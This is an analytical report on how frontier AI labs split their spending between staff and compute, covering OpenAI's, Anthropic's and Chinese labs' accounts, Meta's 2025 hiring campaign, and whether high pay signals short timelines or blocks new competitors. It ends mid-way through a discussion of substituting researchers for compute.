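# What frontier AI labs spend on people, and what it means for competition

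## How much do AI labs spend on people compared with compute?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence group. Their two main costs are staff and compute, which means the chips, data centers and cloud services used to train, test and run models. Pay per employee is among the highest in any industry, but labs spend more on compute than on staff. In available figures for 2024 through 2026, compute accounts for 50% to 70% of a lab's operating expenses and staff for 10% to 35%. Much of the range for staff comes from different definitions of staff costs rather than real differences between labs.

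The evidence is incomplete. Google and Meta publish results only for the whole company, not for their AI groups, so the numbers below exclude both. OpenAI is private, but its accounts leaked in June 2026. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had published theirs in January for their own listings. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has estimated some of the missing figures.

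### What counts as staff cost, and as a share of what

Talent cost here means salaries, bonuses, benefits and stock-based compensation for all staff, including salespeople and lawyers. Talent share is talent cost divided by total operating expenses in the same period. Operating expenses include the cost of serving customers, which some accounts list separately as "cost of revenue", but exclude financing items. That exclusion matters a lot at Anthropic, which had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a market research firm, $21.9 billion of that loss came from changes in the paper value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from spending on people or chips.

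Stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or rights to shares, is awkward to count. The company pays no cash, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller share of it, and accounting rules treat the award as an expense. Suppose a lab grants an engineer shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, so the engineer gains ownership of a quarter of them each year. The lab fixes the value on the day of the grant and records an expense of $1 million a year. If investors triple the lab's valuation a month later, the package is worth $12 million, but the recorded expense stays at $1 million a year. Granting the next hire the same number of shares at the new valuation would add an expense of $3 million a year. Some awards are treated differently. A company has to keep revaluing awards that it will settle in cash, and awards that vest only if the company goes public produce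 no expense until the listing, when several years' worth can be recorded in one quarter.

The stock expense is neither cash spent nor what staff eventually earn, and it can rise steeply even if a lab grants no more shares than before. According to Sacra, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, the expense for granting the same number of shares would be almost sixteen times as high.

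Labs use research compute for experiments and training, and inference compute to run finished models for customers. Labs that rent chips record the rent as an operating expense as they incur it, so it is fairly easy to compare with pay. A lab that owns chips spreads the purchase price over several years, so its recorded compute expense lags well behind its actual spending.

Press reports usually divide stock pay by revenue because investors follow that ratio, but it is a poor guide to how a lab divides its money. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock pay came to 119% of revenue in 2024, and that the company projected 45% for 2025 and under 10% by the end of the decade. The projected ratio falls only because OpenAI expected revenue to grow faster than stock pay. The company still expected stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to TechSpot's summary of a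 Wall Street Journal analysis of OpenAI's disclosures to investors.

Compute costs can also fall relative to revenue while rising in dollars. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used Anthropic's first filing to show that the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, even though its compute costs had quadrupled in the year to that second quarter. Comparing staff costs with revenue can also give a misleading ranking of how much of their spending labs devote to staff. Z.ai's staff cost 267% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, more than double OpenAI's 119%, yet staff made up a smaller share of Z.ai's total spending than stock pay alone did of OpenAI's.

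### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's stock-based compensation in 2024 was equal to 119% of its revenue but 35% of its total costs. The company told investors that this compensation had grown more than fivefold that year, to $4.4 billion, while revenue was $3.7 billion. Total costs were $12.48 billion, including $7.81 billion for research and development, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which is based on audited accounts that the Financial Times then verified independently.

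Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and $1.8 billion to inference. Stock pay was therefore about 65% as large as the compute bill. Epoch based the estimate on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a further $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The $1 billion that OpenAI expensed that year is arguably the better figure for comparison with the audited costs. Using it lowers compute to $5.8 billion and raises stock pay to 76% of compute.

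The audited total should include the whole $4.4 billion of stock pay, because American accounting rules put stock pay in the ordinary cost lines. Neither Zitron nor Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, lists it separately. Subtracting $6.8 billion of compute and $4.4 billion of stock pay from the $12.48 billion total leaves about $1.3 billion for cash salaries, advertising, rent, data and lawyers, which is possible but tight. The lower compute figure leaves $2.3 billion, which is more plausible. In the extreme case where the audited total included none of the stock pay, true costs would have been $16.9 billion and stock pay's share of them 26%.

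There is no reliable figure for OpenAI's cash salaries in 2024, but the same subtraction gives an upper limit. If all the remaining money had gone on cash pay, talent cost would have been $5.7 billion, or 46% of total costs (54% with the lower compute figure). Assuming the audited total includes the stock pay, OpenAI's talent share for 2024 was at least 35% and probably not above the mid-forties.

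Only a small part of the $5 billion of research compute went into the training runs that produced released models. The most expensive of these was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch's assumptions range from 40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 per chip-hour to 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3. These imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Much of the remaining compute spending paid for experiments, so a large part of a lab's compute bill is in effect a budget for its researchers' work. The breakdown is out of date as a guide to current costs, since Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone than OpenAI did in all of 2024.

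In 2025 OpenAI's total costs rose to $34 billion. The published versions of the leaked accounts again have no line for stock pay, so the best available number is still a projection. TechSpot puts it at 46% of revenue, one percentage point above The Information's figure. Applied to the actual revenue of $13.07 billion, that gives $6.0 billion, the same total as TechSpot's average of $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 workers. Both TechSpot numbers probably come from the same investor documents, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Stock pay of $6.0 billion would be 18% of total costs, half the 2024 share.

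The projection may well be too low, because Meta was offering packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars that summer. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses and later dropped its rule that staff must work six months before any equity vests. Still, stock pay would have needed to reach $12 billion, twice the projection, to keep its 2024 share.

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, or 51% of its total costs. This is the closest figure we have for its compute spending that year, but it is only a rough one, because it may include payments for other things and excludes any compute OpenAI bought from other suppliers. The largest part, $10.59 billion, was booked under research and development, and Zitron believes it was mostly for training.

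### The Chinese labs and Anthropic in 2025

The clearest figures come from the smallest companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both published detailed documents for their stock market listings. Epoch AI sorted their costs into staff, compute and other, with stock pay included. MiniMax spent $48 million of $314 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and $180 million on compute. Z.ai spent $72 million of $312 million on staff in the first half of 2025, and $192 million on compute, nearly all of it for research. Theirs are the only rows in the table below that give a complete, separate staff cost for a whole company over more than one quarter. But MiniMax's spending over those nine months was less than 1% of OpenAI's for all of 2025, and it hires largely in a different labor market. The two labs' figures are a useful check on the general pattern but weak evidence of how an American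 lab a hundred times the size splits its spending.

Using press reports of Anthropic's own year-end projections, Epoch estimated the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference, a figure implied by the projected gross margin. Compute was therefore 70% of expenses. The other 30%, or $2.9 billion, covers staff and everything else, so it is an upper limit on the talent share rather than an estimate. That limit may be somewhat too low, because Epoch derived total expenses from a reported EBITDA loss (a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), and companies often exclude stock pay from that measure as well. Epoch calls its Anthropic numbers "somewhat speculative".

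Compute's share of spending has held up, however. Parekh's ratios and growth rates from the later filing imply that compute made up about $2.3 billion of roughly $3.3 billion in total expenses in the first half of 2025, or 71%.

### Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's unaudited results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. Operating expenses for the third quarter totaled $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.863 billion, or 56%. Employee compensation was $1.7 billion (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), or about 10%.

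Whether that $1.7 billion includes stock pay matters, and one can test it using Anthropic's published adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable gifts. For the quarter, that margin was 15%, or about $2.5 billion of profit, while the reported result was a loss of $567 million. The excluded items therefore totaled about $3.1 billion. Of this, $2.0 billion was a charge for matching employees' charitable donations, according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the remaining $1.1 billion, give or take $0.1 billion for rounding, must be stock pay.

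Kabir's average of $106,920 per employee per month implies a staff of about 5,300. The $1.7 billion almost certainly includes stock, in which case cash pay and benefits averaged about $450,000 a year, which is high but believable. If it excludes stock, cash pay averaged $1.3 million a year across the whole company, and the talent share would be 16%.

The donation match is harder to classify. Anthropic owes it only because it has employees who give, and a recruit choosing between offers may well value it, so there is a case for treating it as a benefit. Including it raises the talent share from 10% to 21%. But the money goes to charities rather than employees, and a charge of this size may not recur every quarter. The 10% figure better measures what Anthropic pays its staff, while 21% is closer to what having this particular staff cost the company that quarter. About $4.0 billion of the quarter's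 expenses, or 23%, was for things other than compute, pay and the match.

| Lab and period | Talent share | Compute share | Status of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 35% (stock pay only) | 54% | Audited costs, leaked to Zitron; stock pay as told to investors; compute is Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 18% (stock pay only) | about 51% (payments to Microsoft) | Audited costs, leaked; stock pay is a projection |
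| Anthropic, 2025 | under 30% (includes all other costs) | 70% | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 15% | 57% | Listing documents, sorted by Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 23% | 62% | Listing documents, sorted by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 10%, or 21% with the donation match | 56% | Company filing, unaudited |

### Pay per head and the trend

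Pay per employee is far higher than at earlier technology companies. Kabir's monthly average for Anthropic works out to $1.28 million a year. OpenAI's $1.5 million of stock per worker is seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. It is also 34 times the typical pre-listing level at 18 large technology companies, according to Wall Street Journal figures summarized by TechSpot. These are all averages, which a few very large pay packages can raise substantially.

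OpenAI's British subsidiary is a second case, with better evidence because the company has to file accounts. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, including £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share awards. Staff costs more than quadrupled from £60.7 million in 2024, but without a headcount for that year one can't tell how much of the increase came from higher pay and how much from hiring.

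The British accounts also give a rough way to fill in the missing cash salaries for 2025. If OpenAI as a whole had the same mix of cash and shares, $6.0 billion of stock pay would mean about $9.2 billion of talent cost, or 27% of total expenses. The London staff may not be typical, so this is a guess with some arithmetic behind it. (The subsidiary's own talent share would be useless for the purpose. Its staff costs equal 98% of its administrative expenses, presumably because the American parent pays for the compute.)

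Whether spending on compute has grown faster than pay depends on the lab and the period. At OpenAI, it probably did between 2024 and 2025. Total costs rose 2.7-fold, while stock pay rose by little more than a third, if the projection for it was roughly right.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. Its spending on everything except compute rose from 30% of expenses in 2025 to 44% in the third quarter of 2026. The table's talent shares for Anthropic, 30% and then 10%, aren't comparable because the 30% includes all other non-compute costs. Compute cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Over the same year, the stock pay and charitable gifts that Anthropic excludes from its adjusted profit rose about ninefold, from roughly $0.25 billion to $2.3 billion.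 A soaring valuation would cause such a rise even if a lab kept granting the same number of shares.

The order reversed during 2026. Anthropic's compute expense rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. The same excluded items, without the donation match, stayed between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion in each quarter. Some of the increase in compute expense came from higher prices rather than more capacity, since $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts.

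Anthropic's signed contracts also suggest that pay will be a small share of its spending. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts the part due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, compared with an annualized third-quarter pay bill of $6.8 billion. Not all of the $69.8 billion will count as operating expenses in that year, but pay would have to grow very quickly to keep even a 10% share of those expenses.

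## Does very high pay show that labs expect powerful AI soon?

In the summer of 2025 Meta began building a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, largely by hiring from its rivals. Press reports put some of its offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Such offers are weak evidence of short timelines, meaning the belief that AI able to do most expert work will arrive within a few years. The main reason is that a company with a very large compute budget could sensibly pay a researcher $100 million a year while expecting only modest progress.

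### What Meta paid

In the most expensive hire, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labeling firm, and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The shares carry no voting rights. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares the transaction to earlier license-and-hire deals, in which a large firm takes a startup's key staff without buying the whole company.

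Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of a stake in Scale valued the company at about $29 billion. How much of that $14.3 billion was a hiring cost depends on what the stake was worth without Wang. Meta paid nothing extra for him if the stake was worth the full price, but if it was worth half, Meta paid about $7 billion for Wang and whatever else the deal brought.

Almost all information about individual pay packages comes from unnamed sources. CFO Dive (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers before freezing hiring in its AI division that August. Some offers reached $100 million in total compensation, not per year. Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation models team, got a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2025). TechSpot mentions rare offers of up to $1 billion.

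Claims about what a rival lab pays warrant more caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making the offers look excessive, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how widely Meta was making such offers.

The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal put it at up to $1.5 billion over six years. That figure assumed bonuses and stock would pay out in full, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, and a Meta spokesperson called it "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down at first. He joined in October 2025, after Meta had failed to buy the startup, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg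 still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Nobody has disclosed the terms he accepted.

Meta's accounts allow a rough check on these stories. Meta (2026) reported that company-wide stock-based compensation rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025. Year-on-year growth was 17% over the first three quarters and 38% in the fourth, by which time most of the new hires had arrived. If fourth-quarter growth had also been 17%, stock pay that quarter would have been about $0.9 billion lower. Divided among 50 people, that excess is about $18 million each for the quarter, or $72 million a year. The true average is probably lower, because Meta hired more than 50 people and may well have raised pay for its existing AI staff. The accounts are therefore consistent with packages worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and a few much larger ones, but they make it unlikely that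 $100 million a year in stock was typical.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief financial officer Susan Li attributed faster growth in employee compensation to AI hires. She did so again for the fourth quarter, as quoted in Business Chief's *Meta's Profit Surge* (2026). Meta (2025) expected employee compensation to be the second-largest contributor to expense growth in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because it would be paying the 2025 recruits for a full year.

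Meta's capital spending, most of it for servers and data centers, rose to $72.2 billion in 2025. The $33 billion increase was almost nine times the increase in stock pay. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. The pay and capital spending figures both exclude the Scale stake, which is presumably part of the $18.3 billion that Meta spent on stakes in private companies in 2025. The stake may be the largest single cost of the hiring campaign, but it was not recorded as employee compensation.

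### Departures, vesting and OpenAI's response

Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month (The Decoder, 2025). At least eight people left within two months of the division's launch, but most were long-serving Meta staff, according to TipRanks, summarizing Business Insider. By November, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was reportedly leaving too. The reorganization under Wang had changed whom LeCun reported to (Fortune, 2025).

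Tulloch left in September 2026, after less than a year. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story. Meta was also still gaining people. It hired five founding members of Thinking Machines in spring 2026, and Luke Metz, another founder, later joined from OpenAI, according to CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*.

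Tulloch's case shows how far a reported pay package can exceed what it eventually costs the company. If he had accepted the reported $1.5 billion and it vested evenly over six years, he would have earned at most $250 million a year, and less than that in total by the time he left. If the stock had vested only after a full year, he would have received none of it. When employees leave before their shares vest, the company also reverses any expense it has already recorded for those shares. Long vesting helps retain employees, since a rival may have to compensate them for the shares they leave behind, but it evidently wasn't enough to keep Tulloch.

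Meta's offers also pushed up pay elsewhere. In August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, to members of its research and engineering teams, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. It later dropped its six-month wait for vesting, under which someone who left after five months kept none of their equity. The change makes an offer safer for recruits without increasing the number of shares, but it also means they lose less by leaving early, so it looks more useful for recruiting people than for keeping them.

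### The argument from pay to timelines

The argument that high pay reveals short timelines has three steps:

1. Firms pay only what they expect to earn back.
2. Sums this large pay back only if AI soon becomes enormously valuable.
3. Labs that pay them therefore expect powerful AI soon.

Gizmodo's *The Hidden Cost of OpenAI’s Genius* comes close to this argument. It describes OpenAI's stock awards as a bet on creating the first superintelligence and adds, "If they succeed, the financial cost will seem trivial." But it also considers the possibility that the bet fails and the money is wasted. OpenAI could make such a bet without being confident that it will pay off.

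Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended the spending without committing to a date for superintelligence. On the October 2025 earnings call, he said some people expected it in a few years and others in "5 years, 7 years, or longer". He argued for building capacity early so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence came later, he said, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business, and at worst it would slow construction for a while.

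Zuckerberg was talking about data centers, but the same reasoning can justify high pay. Suppose a research team costs $5 billion a year for three years, and reaching superintelligence early would be worth $1 trillion to the company. The team pays for itself if it raises the chance of that outcome by 1.5 percentage points, so someone who thinks early superintelligence is unlikely could still approve the budget.

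This fallback may be weaker than Zuckerberg suggested. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan told clients that investors saw Meta's AI spending as much riskier than its peers' because Meta couldn't rent out spare capacity, CFO Dive reported. Meta's shares fell more than 10% the day after the call.

That reaction also suggests that the people setting pay may be wrong about what they will earn back. When several firms bid for something whose value none of them knows, the winner is often the one that overestimated it most. High pay at several labs is also not independent evidence of what each believes, because one company's optimism or mistake can raise pay across the industry. OpenAI's bonuses, for example, followed Meta's offers.

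### How much a researcher has to achieve

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a transformation of the economy could repay these sums. Consider an illustrative calculation, whose assumptions no lab has endorsed. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to about $39 billion. A researcher who makes that compute 0.25% more productive saves the lab about $100 million a year, because it needs slightly less compute for the same results. The improvement needed to cover a researcher's pay is their annual pay divided by the lab's annual compute spending.

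| Annual compute spending | Break-even at $100 million a year | Break-even at $250 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024: $6.8 billion | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualized: $39 billion | 0.25% | 0.63% |
| Meta, 2025 capital spending: $72 billion | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| Meta, 2026 capital spending, middle of its forecast: $140 billion | 0.07% | 0.18% |

The Meta rows understate the gain needed to justify the pay, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years and much of it supports advertising and social media. Even so, a quarter of a percent is a modest target for someone who decides which experiments to run and when to abandon them. Preventing one failed training run on the scale of GPT-4.5 would save enough to cover the salary.

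A researcher's contribution should be compared with that of the next-best candidate, who would also have improved something. Some researchers affect only training and experiments. If those make up 60% of compute, as in Anthropic's projections for 2025, the break-even improvement rises from 0.25% to about 0.42%. A whole team is also harder to justify than one person. Fifty people at $100 million each would have to make Anthropic's compute 13% more productive, or Meta's 2026 spending 3.6% more productive. No lab could reliably measure a 0.25% contribution from one person, so these salaries depend on managers' judgment.

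The calculation also takes the compute budget as given. A lab might have a $39 billion compute bill because it expects powerful AI soon, or because customers are already paying for its models. Zuckerberg argued more generally in a July 2025 interview that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should compete hard for the few dozen researchers who will use it. If compute spending explains high pay in this way, the pay adds little evidence about a lab's beliefs beyond the compute budget itself.

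OpenAI's projection that stock pay would fall below 10% of revenue by the end of the decade is more direct evidence. TechSpot reports that stock pay was expected to grow by $3 billion a year, while CTech, summarizing the same newspaper's reporting, gives $3 billion in total by 2030. Stock pay was roughly $6 billion in 2025, so it would reach about $21 billion by 2030 on TechSpot's figure or $9 billion on CTech's. Revenue would then have to exceed $210 billion or $90 billion, compared with $13 billion in 2025. Both are very ambitious, but a company could plausibly reach the lower figure by selling good software, without AI that does most expert work.

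### Other reasons to pay so much

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* explains how small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay. This happens when two conditions hold. Customers must see lesser performers as poor substitutes for the best, as when several mediocre singers can't replace one great one. Performers must also be able to reach a larger audience at little extra cost, as singers can with recordings. The best performers can then serve most of the market, so pay rises faster than ability from one performer to the next.

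A lab's compute budget corresponds to a singer's audience. If one researcher makes compute 0.5% more productive and another 0.4%, the difference is worth $39 million a year on a $39 billion budget, but only $100,000 at a startup that spends $100 million on compute. This explanation fits the rise in top pay as compute budgets have grown, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about timelines. The comparison is imperfect because audiences can hear who sings best, whereas outsiders often can't tell who was responsible for a model that hundreds of people built.

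A lab may also value a hire because a rival loses that person. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. But the benefit lasts only as long as the recruit stays, and two of the recruits, Verma and Knight, returned to OpenAI within weeks.

Meta had a particular reason to overpay because it was behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in spring 2025, and it didn't release what Gerut calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026. Researchers who can work at a leading lab may want extra money to join one trying to catch up. But this can't explain high pay everywhere, since TNW reported in August 2026 that Anthropic, one of the leaders, paid the highest salaries in the industry.

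Private labs can pay so much partly because their shares are highly valued. A lab whose valuation has risen sharply can offer shares worth millions by giving up a tiny fraction of the company, without spending cash. High pay in shares therefore reflects investors' beliefs about AI at least as much as managers' beliefs.

### Should expected automation raise or lower researchers' pay?

A lab that expects AI to do its research within a few years could have reason to pay researchers less, so very high pay doesn't necessarily show that labs expect powerful AI soon. If a lab promises a researcher $250 million a year for six years and AI takes over the work after three, the researcher would have to generate $1.5 billion of value in three years to justify the package, or $500 million a year. The lab could dismiss the researcher and avoid paying for unvested shares, but then it had no reason to promise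 six years.

Until then, though, automation could make the best researchers more valuable. Someone who directs many AI systems influences more work than someone who directs five colleagues, just as a good decision matters more with a larger compute budget. A few months' lead would also matter more if the first lab to automate research could then extend its lead over the others. A lab that expects powerful AI soon might therefore pay a great deal for a few people now, but offer little for their work five years from now and hire few beginners.

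That pattern would be more informative than the size of any package. The evidence on vesting is mixed. OpenAI's earlier vesting is consistent with a lab that cares most about the near future, but also with ordinary competition for recruits. The six years in Tulloch's reported offer don't fit well with an expectation of powerful AI soon, unless Meta mainly wanted to make it expensive for him to leave.

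Whether labs pay in cash or shares should also be evidence of what they expect. Managers who privately expect AI to become far more valuable than investors expect should consider their own shares underpriced and prefer to pay in cash. OpenAI pays heavily in shares, which looks like evidence that its managers don't hold this belief, but its large losses may leave it little choice.

Evidence from junior hiring is equally ambiguous so far. According to Meta (2026), the company cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, around a tenth of its workforce, while its AI spending was rising. A company might do that because it is preparing for AI to take over skilled work or because it needs money for data centers. Cuts across a social media company also don't show whether its AI lab is hiring fewer junior researchers.

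Compute contracts that run for decades, like some of those behind Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments, show that a lab expects lasting demand for compute. A lab would want them whether powerful AI arrived in 2028 or AI grew into a large but ordinary industry over 20 years. There would be stronger evidence that a lab expects powerful AI soon if it paid heavily for capacity it could use only in the next two or three years, beyond what its customers needed. Meta has tried to keep its plans flexible. Li said on the October 2025 call that the company was preparing data center sites in stages so that it could add capacity quickly if needed, and arranging partnerships that left it a choice about future compute.

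## Does the cost of talent keep competitors out?

For a newcomer to frontier AI, the wage bill is a small obstacle compared with the cost of compute. Pay is a problem mainly because the newcomer's offers have to compete with stock in companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A few labs probably do employ most of the people who know how to build the best models, but that expertise moves between firms quickly.

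### Staff numbers, moves and retention

*The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, when OpenAI had 770. OpenAI had about 4,000 in 2025. Anthropic's pay figures imply that it had about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, which means its staff grew about 2.8-fold a year from late 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of two- to threefold a year at frontier labs from 2023 to 2025.

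At that pace, most employees are recent hires. If a lab's staff doubles in a year, at least half of its employees at year's end joined during the year. Labs that all grow this fast can't hire mainly from one another, which means many new employees must be learning the work on the job. But these headcounts include sales and legal staff, and they don't show what share of the best researchers the labs employ.

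In May 2025, just before Meta's hiring campaign, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from public career profiles that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. OpenAI was larger and had more people to lose, which may explain part of that ratio. Even at Anthropic, which had the best retention, one recruit in five left within two years, taking what they had learned with them.

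The record of inventions also suggests that expertise is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those companies also had the most compute, so it is unclear from their record how much of the advantage came from their people.

### Payroll and compute commitments

Anthropic's compute and lease commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 are about ten times its annualized pay bill. The full $895 billion in commitments is about 130 times that bill, but Rijo notes that it is spread over about two decades.

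Much of this money goes to a few suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first filing, in October 2026, showed that it owed at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. A newcomer would have to persuade the same kind of supplier to reserve or build capacity for it. Anthropic can point to its cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

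Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. But if two labs with a 20% share grew their compute a third faster than the world total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026 by the time Epoch published this in May.

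Owning chips isn't enough either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai have released capable models while spending relatively little on staff. Their combined staff costs annualize to about $208 million, based on the first three quarters of 2025 for MiniMax and the first half for Z.ai. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch alone up to $250 million a year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well on a cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

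An American startup couldn't easily copy those budgets. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, another Chinese lab. The Chinese examples also show only that a lab with a small payroll can stay within some months of the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so we can infer little from their lag about what a small staff could do with a frontier compute budget.

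### Why pay can still stop a newcomer

Suppose a researcher would give up $10 million of unvested shares by leaving a lab worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. The lab could match a $10 million offer with about 0.001% of its stock. A startup worth $1 billion would need to offer 1% of its stock to replace those shares, and hiring 50 such people would take half of its stock.

The startup's shares have more room to grow, which helps it recruit. A hundredfold rise would make the startup worth $100 billion, but the same rise would make the lab worth $97 trillion. A recruit who sees a 5% chance of that hundredfold rise, and otherwise expects nothing, might accept 0.2% of the startup instead of 1%. Fifty recruits would then cost 10% of the company, before allowing for risk or for shares issued later. The price of talent therefore depends heavily on how likely recruits think the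 startup is to succeed.

Well-known founders can partly overcome the cost of talent by raising money at a high valuation before they have much to sell. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation.

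Both then lost founders to Meta. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence in the summer of 2025, and Thinking Machines lost Tulloch and five other founding members. Raising billions let these companies hire strong teams, but other companies kept bidding for the people they hired.

Anthropic is the clearest success among startups founded by former lab staff. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, when entry was much cheaper. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company following the same path today would have to raise far more to train a competitive model.

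### Can people replace compute?

A newcomer with excellent researchers but little compute can catch up only if its researchers can make up for some of the missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, labs would use four times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2, about 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5, and the same amount with an elasticity of zero.

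Two inputs are substitutes if their elasticity of substitution is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If researchers and compute are strong complements, a brilliant team without chips soon runs out of useful work.

For a long time nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a debate that relied on a study of other parts of the economy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate using data on AI labs. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

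Their baseline model compares compute per employee with the relative price of labor:

ln(K/H) = a + σ ln(w/r)

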